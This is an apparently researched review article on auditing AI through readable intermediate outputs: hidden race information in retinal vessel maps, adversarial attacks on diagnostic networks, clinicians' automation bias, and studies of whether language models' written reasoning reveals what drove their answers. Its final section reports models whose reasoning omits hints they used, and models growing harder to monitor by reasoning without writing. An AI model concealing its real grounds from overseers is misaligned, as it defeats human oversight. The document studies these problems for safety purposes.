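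No threshold removed the information about race while leaving a useful map. At a threshold of 200, a person can hardly make out the vessels, but the network still told the two groups apart well. Its performance fell close to chance only at about 250, where almost nothing remains of the image. Maps with only the faintest pixels look completely black to a person when shown in grey, but the network's AUC on them was 0.965.

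Results for single images were lower, at 0.959 for the full grey map and 0.795 for a skeleton thresholded at 200. There were about 17 photographs per infant, and combining them strengthens a weak signal. A diagnostic system that receives only one photograph therefore has less information than a reader might infer from the table.

The paper's main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of those labelled Black who are Black, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Guessing would score about 0.39. The full grey maps scored 0.938 for single images and 0.995 for infants. A second researcher repeated part of the experiment with a new division of the infants and a different training procedure, and got 0.97 and 0.96, which makes a simple mistake in the set-up unlikely. Coyner and colleagues state that human graders cannot tell race from these maps, though they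 didn't ask any graders to try.

### Different vessels or a different drawing?

Coyner and colleagues consider two explanations. The vessels themselves may differ between Black and White infants in ways that a network can detect but a person can't. Or the U-Net may draw the same vessels differently when the background is darker.

They favour the second explanation. White infants made up 93% of the U-Net's own training set, so it may be worse at finding the edges or far ends of vessels in darker eyes. It may also confuse retinal vessels with those of the choroid, the layer behind the retina. Its maps did contain more vessel pixels for White infants, and some of this difference remained after thresholding and thinning. The faint pixels also support this explanation. A brightness of 10 corresponds to a probability of 4%, so the U-Net rated these faint pixels as almost certainly not main vessels,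 yet they were enough to predict race. This evidence is inconclusive, however, because the real vessels leave gaps in such an image, and a network might recognise their layout from the gaps.

Coyner and colleagues say this explanation can't fully account for the results. The U-Net had learned from grey images with adjusted contrast, which should have removed much of the difference in pigment.

Real differences in vessel width can't be the full explanation, since the skeletons have no widths. But vessels also vary in how they branch and twist. One earlier study that the team cites compared Chinese, Malay and Indian people, whose eyes have similar pigmentation, and still found differences in width, branching and twisting. Another found wider vessels in East Asian than in White children, and attributed this to how contrast affects the detection of vessel edges.

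Later measurements on adults haven't settled the matter. Rudnicka, Welikala and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial intelligence (AI) enabled retinal vasculometry key to the identification age*, automatically measured blood vessels in retinal photographs of 88,052 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. Compared with White participants, Asian and Black participants had arteries about 2 to 3 micrometres wider and veins 5 to 6 micrometres narrower. Their arteries were also less twisted, and their veins more twisted. These differences were much larger than those associated with risk factors for heart disease.

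*Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning* (Injety, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also used UK Biobank photographs, but with different software, and found the opposite for veins. Those around the optic nerve were about 6% wider in Black participants than in White participants. The results also differ for vessel density, which Rudnicka and colleagues found to be lower in Asian and Black participants and Injety and colleagues found to be generally higher.

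The results may differ partly because of who was studied. Injety and colleagues included 6,843 participants, all with no recorded disease. Only 164 were Black, and they were on average about six years younger than the White participants. Vessels narrow with age, so the 6% probably includes an age effect. But if two programs can give opposite results for whether veins are wider or narrower, some of the apparent anatomical difference may come from the software. That fits the explanation Coyner and colleagues favour but doesn't prove it, and neither study looked at infants. Comparing the machine's maps with experts' hand-drawn maps would give more direct evidence, provided the experts could see vessels equally well in dark and light eyes.

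### Available is not the same as used

Coyner and colleagues trained their networks to predict race and tested no diagnostic network, so their experiment shows that the maps contain information about race, but not that any diagnostic system uses it.

A diagnostic network would learn to use race only if that reduced its training errors. Suppose that 30% of the Black infants in a training set have the disease and 10% of the White infants do, perhaps because of which hospitals supplied the photographs. If a map's vessels fit either diagnosis equally well, the best estimate of the chance of disease is 30% for a Black infant and 10% for a White one. A network that can detect race from faint pixels will tend to learn this difference. A doctor comparing two such maps, one from each group, would see similar vessels and not know why the estimates differed. If the disease were equally common in both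 groups and looked the same in both, using race would not reduce the network's errors.

Coyner and colleagues say that detection systems relying on these maps have performed well in various populations. Several of these researchers may receive royalties from one such system, which their universities have licensed to a company. Good performance in every group is important for patients, but a network could achieve it while still using race. To test whether a network does this, an auditor could black out all pixels with a brightness of 10 or less, which leaves the map looking the same to a reader, and count how many diagnoses change.

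### Race in X-rays and other scans

Networks can recognise race even in images that don't record colour, unlike photographs of the eye, where pigment is an obvious possible cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell race from such images.

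The team looked for a simple explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave only about 0.65. The information was spread across the X-ray, since the networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of it as with the whole. When the researchers kept only the fine detail, the networks still did well on images in which a person could no longer recognise any anatomy. Blurring hurt performance more, reducing the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

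In one earlier study, a model recognized race from chest X-rays much less well, with an AUC of 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method, which adapted a network already trained on other X-rays, may have limited the model's performance.

These networks received whole images rather than a readable intermediate step. The findings still matter for two-stage systems because a first stage is unlikely to filter out by accident information spread so widely through an image. Coyner and colleagues also recommend checking OCT scans, which the Moorfields system uses.

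Gichoya and colleagues also connect their results to the known problem that some chest X-ray systems wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Recognition of race is a possible mechanism, but here too the experiments show only that the information is present.

### Detectors that look for lesions

Systems for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, can use a narrower readable step than a vessel map. The best known is IDx-DR, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. It has separate detectors, most of them neural networks, for the signs an eye doctor would look for, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), bleeding, and exudates (fatty deposits). A second, separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result.

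How narrow the step is depends on what the detectors pass to the second stage. A patent application from the company behind IDx-DR, *Systems and Methods for Feature Detection in Retinal Images* (Niemeijer, Amelon and colleagues, 2019), covers several versions, including one that passes on a heat map of where the lesions are and another that passes on summary numbers, such as a histogram. A heat map could carry much of the same kind of hidden detail as a vessel map, while a few summary numbers would carry far less. The application doesn't establish which version the company sells.

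It also describes a way to make the detectors respond to what they are meant to detect. Engineers train a detector, collect the images on which it reports a nonexistent lesion or misses a real one, add these to the training set, and repeat. This process systematically searches for counterexamples that expose a stand-in, like the strawberry for the "red fruit" detector.

Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, compared this design with ordinary networks that go straight from the photograph to the diagnosis. Reported accuracy on normal images was equally good for both kinds. The team made small changes to photographs of diseased eyes to try to cause errors. Their method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase a network's error, changes the pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats.

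According to a later review, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), accuracy fell by 45% for the image-based network and by 0.6% for the lesion-based system. A year before the original study, some of the same researchers had presented related work in *Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017).

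The gap is very large, but the test was easier for the lesion-based system. The researchers designed the changes to fool a separate image-based network, then tried them on both systems. Changes that fool one network often fool similar ones, and the image-based system resembled that separate network more closely. A fairer comparison would also have included changes designed to fool the lesion detectors, which are mostly neural networks too.

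The researchers also had a commercial interest. Three of the paper's authors worked for IDx, and the patent application lists those three and a fourth author, Michael Abràmoff, as inventors. This makes an independent replication more valuable than usual, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

Even taken at face value, the result provides little evidence about hidden information of the kind Coyner and colleagues found. It suggests that the lesion-based decision doesn't depend on the particular faint patterns that mislead an image-based network. Pigment, by contrast, affects the contrast of the whole photograph. A darker background could slightly and consistently lower every detector's confidence, and the second stage could pick up this shift from the detectors' outputs.

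### Claims about race, and the systems in use today

The developers of IDx-DR expected its lesion-based design to reduce the risk of racial bias, because doctors around the world have used the same lesions for over a century. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a trial of a newer version, describing systems based on lesion detectors as "racially and ethnically invariant to retinal pigmentation". By contrast, Coyner and colleagues, writing about biomarkers in general, warn that systems trained on eye photographs may be biased even if they use biomarkers instead of raw images.

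The trials support a more modest claim, that accuracy didn't differ measurably between groups. In 2018, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, and race had no significant effect on either figure. But only 198 of the 819 people in the analysis had the disease. If the disease was equally common in all groups, about 55 of them were Black, which leaves a detection rate of 87% uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The analysis also left out 73 people who lacked a usable result or reference grading, and 47% of them were Black, compared with 28% of the people in the analysis.

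The 2024 trial, which analyzed 567 participants, 98 of them Black, also found no significant racial differences. This result does not establish whether the detectors' outputs contain information about pigment. Someone could test that with Coyner and colleagues' method, by training a network to predict race from the outputs.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have the product, now called LumineticsCore. The newer version, LumineticsGo, works with a cheaper handheld camera. In the 2024 trial, which its maker funded, LumineticsGo detected 79.6% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 88.4% of the others. The FDA had not yet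 authorised it when the trial's results came out.

Shah and colleagues present the detectors' outputs as a way to explain the diagnosis. But in both trials, the system reported only whether it had detected disease or that the image quality was too poor. A clinic can use such a result without anyone seeing which lesions led to it.

The lesion outputs would help someone investigate mistakes. In the 2018 trial, IDx-DR correctly cleared a larger share of people over 65 than of younger people. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because the surface of a younger retina is often shiny, and the system can mistake the reflections for exudates. The system also gave a positive result to 13 of the 26 people who had drusen or wasting of the pigment layer, compared with 29% of all participants. Neither condition is a sign of diabetic retinopathy, though some of the 13 may have had retinopathy as well.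 Drusen are pale deposits that can look like exudates, so an eye doctor could compare a list of the detected lesions with the photograph to see whether the exudate detector had responded to drusen.

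## Do people who read the intermediate output catch mistakes?

A person who checks a system's list of lesions against the photograph can still miss a mistake. Researchers have tested how well people notice mistakes using tissue maps, lists of concepts and other kinds of explanation. Seeing more of how a system reached its answer has sometimes improved people's decisions, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch the system's errors.

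### Judging a map by eye

Wilson, Chopra and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and Clinical Applicability of Whole-Volume Automated Segmentation of Optical Coherence Tomography*, asked three retinal specialists to judge maps of 173 scans from Moorfields patients. The maps showed four signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina. Each scan had one map from a segmentation model and two that experts had drawn by hand. The specialists ranked the model's map as better than or comparable to at least one expert's in 127 scans (73%). They gave a neutral or positive rating to 78% of the model's maps and 89% of the experts'.

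The team also used the Dice coefficient to measure how closely the model's maps matched the experts'. The coefficient is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size, so two ten-point outlines that share five points score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.78. Some of these are low for maps that specialists mostly found acceptable, and Wilson and colleagues concluded that the specialists' judgements were needed as well as the scores.

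The score and a doctor's judgment can differ because shifting the outline of a small pocket of fluid by a point or two lowers the score a lot, while a doctor mainly wants to know whether there is fluid and roughly how much. This tolerance for small boundary errors is a weakness for auditing, because a specialist could approve a map whose boundaries carry hidden information. Clinicians also can't check everything, since drawing one complete map by hand took the experts up to 50 hours.

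### Diagnosing with the Moorfields map

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the Moorfields system's map helps people diagnose patients. Thirty optometrists from the hospital each diagnosed 30 patients. For every patient, they had the scan, a photograph of the retina and basic clinical details. For ten patients they also saw the system's diagnosis, and for another ten they saw both its diagnosis and its map. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

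| What the optometrists saw | All cases | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 81 | n/a | n/a |
| Diagnosis | 75 | 95 | 28 |
| Diagnosis and map | 68 | 83 | 33 |

When the system was wrong, the map made no significant difference, and most of the optometrists' errors repeated the system's. When the system was right, the map led more optometrists to reject its diagnosis. The optometrists still reported more trust in the system after using it with the map.

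Two patients account for 16 of the 25 correct answers lost when the system was right. One had a healthy eye, but the map marked tiny patches of epiretinal membrane, and seven optometrists diagnosed that condition. The other had dry macular degeneration, but the map marked small pockets of fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which needs urgent treatment.

The map wasn't exactly wrong in either case, because the people who labelled its training scans were told to mark every trace of a membrane. The second stage was trained on diagnoses by doctors, who ignore traces that don't matter. The optometrists could see the label but not how little weight it had in the second stage. Carmichael and colleagues add that some specialists might have agreed with the "wrong" answers.

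These results don't show that the system would make diagnoses worse in a clinic, since the researchers deliberately chose many cases where its output was wrong or ambiguous. They also used different patients for each format, matched for diagnosis and difficulty, so a couple of awkward cases could have produced much of the gap. Optometrists took a median of about 90 seconds per case, but some were probably doing other things at the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the map slowed them down.

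### Correcting outlines in radiotherapy

Unlike the optometrists, who couldn't edit the map, doctors in radiotherapy routinely correct a machine's outlines of tumours and organs before anyone uses them to plan the radiation dose. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied this in patients with bladder cancer. The accuracy of the outlines after doctors had checked them depended strongly on how accurate they had been before. The team attributes this to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) suggests that the risk is especially relevant here because the outlines already look complete and plausible.

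Correcting a machine's outlines can still give better results than drawing them from scratch. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) reports a test, run by the model's developers, in which 17 radiation oncologists worked on 305 cases with and without the model's outlines. All 17 were faster and more accurate with them. But the unedited outlines already closely matched an expert panel's (an overlap of 0.92 out of 1), and the most experienced doctors left about two thirds unchanged. Doctors can improve their results by accepting good outlines, without catching any mistakes.

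Greater agreement between doctors is also hard to interpret. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* reports that doctors' outlines became more alike when they started from the machine's. This could happen because the machine helped them find the right boundary or because they left the same errors in place.

### Who corrects concepts, and which ones?

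*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of concept bottlenecks with real users. The researchers recruited members of the public online and analysed the answers of 705 of them. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the system for that task used concepts such as "time pressure". The other group told two species of sparrow apart, and their system used concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, and the system was right about eight of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people with different kinds of help.

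| Help given | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| System's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and six concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people who had no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Concepts did help people catch wrong answers about emails. When the system was wrong, people who could see but not change its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The difference was barely significant, and there was no significant gain for birds.

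People changed incorrect concepts more often than correct ones. With birds, they changed 33% of the incorrect concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept such as "time pressure" applies, they changed 22% and 9%. Most incorrect concepts stayed that way, partly because about a third of the people who could make changes never did. The others changed roughly half of the incorrect bird concepts and a third of the incorrect email concepts. Koh and colleagues, by contrast, simulated corrections by replacing every concept they considered with its recorded value.

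In the bird task, people answered correctly 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. In the email task, there was almost no difference (82% and 83%). Among people who could change concepts in the bird task, those who did so at least once were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer (79%). But excluding people who never made a change means the groups are no longer random, and more careful people may be more likely to try the controls. Bogani and colleagues think carefulness can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. Their argument isn't decisive, because being careful may help more when the evidence is visible in a photograph.

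Confidence rose only in the bird task, where people who could change concepts were more confident than people without help. In both tasks, people who did change concepts rated the system lower on one of eight trust questions, the one about whether it could outperform a novice. The lower rating may be a reasonable response to seeing the system's mistakes.

### Better concepts without better diagnoses

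In a smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged ten images of skin lesions using a system with a slider for each of 22 concepts. The system was right about seven of the ten images. Seven of the clinicians moved the sliders, 93 times in total. About half of these changes looked like corrections, and the rest looked like experiments to see how the system would respond.

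The changes generally kept the concepts as accurate or made them more accurate, but mostly didn't improve the system's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered its diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the clinicians and the second stage gave weight to different concepts. Earlier experiments with side channels showed that correcting only some of the concepts can also make an answer worse. The clinicians who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, though the study had so few people that it could have missed a ten-point difference.

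When clinicians adjusted the sliders, they agreed with the system's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% on other images. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders brought clinicians' trust closer to the system's accuracy of 70%. But the clinicians may have used the sliders mainly on diagnoses they already doubted. A clinician could also agree with the system 70% of the time and still accept its wrong answers.

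The team also studied 104 people playing blackjack, where the concepts described the cards and anyone could check them at a glance. Players with an accurate system made the best move 91.0% of the time if they could see its concepts and 84.6% if they saw only its advice. With a less accurate system, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Together, these gains were only just statistically significant. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further, although they kept making changes when the system had misread the cards and gradually stopped when it had read them correctly.

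Showing fewer concepts may work better. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave clinicians a system that named the features of a skin lesion and marked where they were. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that the study had 116 participants. Their confidence and trust rose significantly compared with using a plain AI system, but their accuracy did not.

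Some of the same researchers then showed dermatologists only the feature the system was most confident about. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis alone and later with the explanation too. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of a little under half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Eye tracking suggests that the explanation added only about a second of viewing time per image.

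This is a real benefit, but the dermatologists were also seeing each image a second time. The team found no significant difference between the two rounds on images the system got wrong. The design also wasn't a true bottleneck, because the network produced the features and the diagnosis in parallel.

### Explanations of a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect people from a system with a known fault. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the percentage-point change from this figure.

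| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, which was not a significant improvement (the plausible range was from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its explanation highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

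The explanations were heat maps of the regions that had influenced the model, not intermediate outputs from which it computed the diagnosis, so we can't infer from the result how clinicians would do with a list of findings. A list might make such a bias easier to see if "low bone density" appeared on it. But if the model had encoded age in the decimals of a lung finding, clinicians would have had even less to notice than they did with the heat maps.

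### When seeing the workings makes errors harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readers do better when they can see the whole rule. In the study, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, which in its simplest form added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some people saw the weights.

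People who saw the simple version's weights were better at predicting the model's prices. But in three of the four experiments, they also stayed closer than people who didn't see the weights to the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which it greatly overpriced. The reported statistics imply a modest effect of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

The exception was an experiment in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that, without this step, the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of rooms. So in the last experiment, they showed some people a message saying the apartment was unusual. The message improved their estimates, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

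Both remedies would be easy to try with a two-stage medical system. A radiologist could record the findings before seeing the machine's list, or the system could flag unusual images. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would overprice, while a hospital would have to build a detector for unusual cases. The detector could miss cases in which hidden information changes the decision, because they may look ordinary.

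## Does the written reasoning of language models work as a readable intermediate step?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, seems easier to audit than a list of concepts, because nobody has to fix a vocabulary in advance and anyone can follow an argument. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

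But when a single model writes the reasoning and then answers, the text is not a bottleneck:

```
One model
   question ──> reasoning ──> answer
   question ────────────────> answer

Two models
   question ──> first model ──> text ──> second model ──> answer
```

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the question and everything written so far through a fixed number of layers, which produce numbers without labels, called *activations*. The answer therefore depends directly on the question as well as on the written reasoning.

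A standard model computes its activations from the question and the written reasoning, so they contain no information that a reader of both lacks. But the reader can't see which parts of the question affected the answer, or how, because the model can also use the question directly, without writing down how it does so.

That path can only carry out as many successive steps as the layers allow. A longer calculation has to go through written tokens, because only these can feed a result back into the first layer. The text can therefore be a bottleneck for long calculations, even though information can bypass it. Much of the debate about written reasoning is about which tasks are hard enough to require written steps.

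In the arrangement with two models, the first might summarise a patient's records and the second recommend treatment from the summary. The summary is a true bottleneck if the second model receives nothing else, but if the designers also give it the records, it can use them directly and bypass the summary.

### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied intervention tests to written reasoning. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The samples were about four sentences long, which is short by today's standards.

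In the first test, the team cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the answer with half the reasoning, or none, is the same as with all of it, the rest didn't determine the answer. In the second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the team changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer to that question clearly depended on the text.

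The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give scores for how often the edit changed the answer, averaged over the places where the team made it. A score of 0 means the edit never changed the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
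| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning mattered most on algebra, where it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions it changed fewer than 10% of answers, so most of the explanations there had no effect on the answer. A gain in accuracy doesn't reliably show how much the answers depend on the reasoning. On logic puzzles, reasoning barely improved the score, but the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

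The team also tested whether the wording of the reasoning hid information. A second model, which did not have the question, paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same. Paraphrasing is like rounding a soft value, since it keeps the meaning and discards the exact form. The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly lenient. The original model wrote the last part itself, so it could have restored anything the paraphrase removed, and the team compared accuracy instead of counting changed answers. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, which suggests that this model wasn't using the extra tokens for useful unwritten calculations.

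Larger models relied on their written reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the sums got easier, probably because a model that can already do a task needs the written reasoning less.

### Influences the reasoning leaves out

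Like corrections to a concept, these edits can't rule out other influences on the answer. To test for those, researchers add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues tested models with biased prompts in 2023. In one version, the position of the right answer followed a pattern across the worked examples in the prompt. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias while the reasoning gave other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained specifically to reason. They added hints that pointed to an answer, then looked at the cases where a model had used one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

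Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a model as influenced if its answer changed to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that used text. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. Another method searched for keywords first and used judges only for unclear cases. The table gives the percentage of influenced cases that each method counted as faithful.

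| Hint | Judge | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's row shows how much the result depends on the definition. Nearly all of the texts mentioned the professor, but the judge judged that in almost half of them the argument didn't rest on the professor's opinion. A text might note the opinion, discuss the subject matter, and then arrive at the professor's answer as if independently. Such a text would pass a keyword search but mislead a reader about what decided the answer.

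By the judge's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of influenced cases, with no clear relationship to size. These percentages aren't comparable between studies. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the cases counted as influenced may be coincidences, because a model that changes its answer for another reason will sometimes choose the hinted option.

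Readers can miss what influenced a model's answer if they don't have access to its full reasoning. Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, only the working text acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the working text nor the answer did. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases. Some developers show users only a summary of the working text, so readers also have to trust the summary.

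Even on ordinary questions without planted hints, written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, though much less often than the hint tests might suggest. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for clearly illogical steps presented as sound. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, 5 of 114 in its reasoning mode, and 2 of 172 by DeepSeek-R1.

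### When the model has to write it down

The hints in these tests are so easy to use that a model that reads "the answer is B" can choose B without writing anything first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that this makes the tests a poor guide to the kinds of reasoning an overseer most wants to catch. It repeated the experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

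They first replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer then meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. They wrote 131 clues. Some gave the answer, while others required work, such as adding 4,002 to the length of a given phrase. For each clue, they measured how often the model could work it out without writing anything. If it could do so at most 1% of the time, they classed the clue as needing written reasoning.

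METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with clues of that kind. It found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the text shows the calculation, although it is wrong about where the numbers came from. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard, which requires the text to mention the clue, even on hard clues.

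The relaxed standard is enough for many purposes. METR gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had really solved the problem. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was so easy that the solver didn't need to write anything. Even if the reasoning doesn't mention a clue, it can show that one was used by jumping to the answer of a very hard problem without working it out.

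If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR's prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which they otherwise often ignored, and this may have made the reasoning more open than usual. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that when a model can't do a calculation without written reasoning, that reasoning shows a good deal about the calculation.

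Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for preserving readable reasoning on a similar idea. Overseers can check the text for signs that a system intends to misbehave, though they will miss some misbehaviour, as with every other known method of oversight. They call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how their training and design decisions might affect it.

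Monitorability, the property they want to preserve, is weaker than auditability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor can correctly flag a suspicious run without revealing why the system gave a particular answer. An auditor asking why a model recommended surgery needs the text to contain the considerations that decided the recommendation, even if nothing looks suspicious.

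### Newer models need less writing

For a while the measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not materially reduce monitorability. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match the capabilities of a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that smaller models rely more on what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to tailor the text to a reader.

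Later in 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the reasoning was central to the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

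In December, AISI published its own results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The technical report concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

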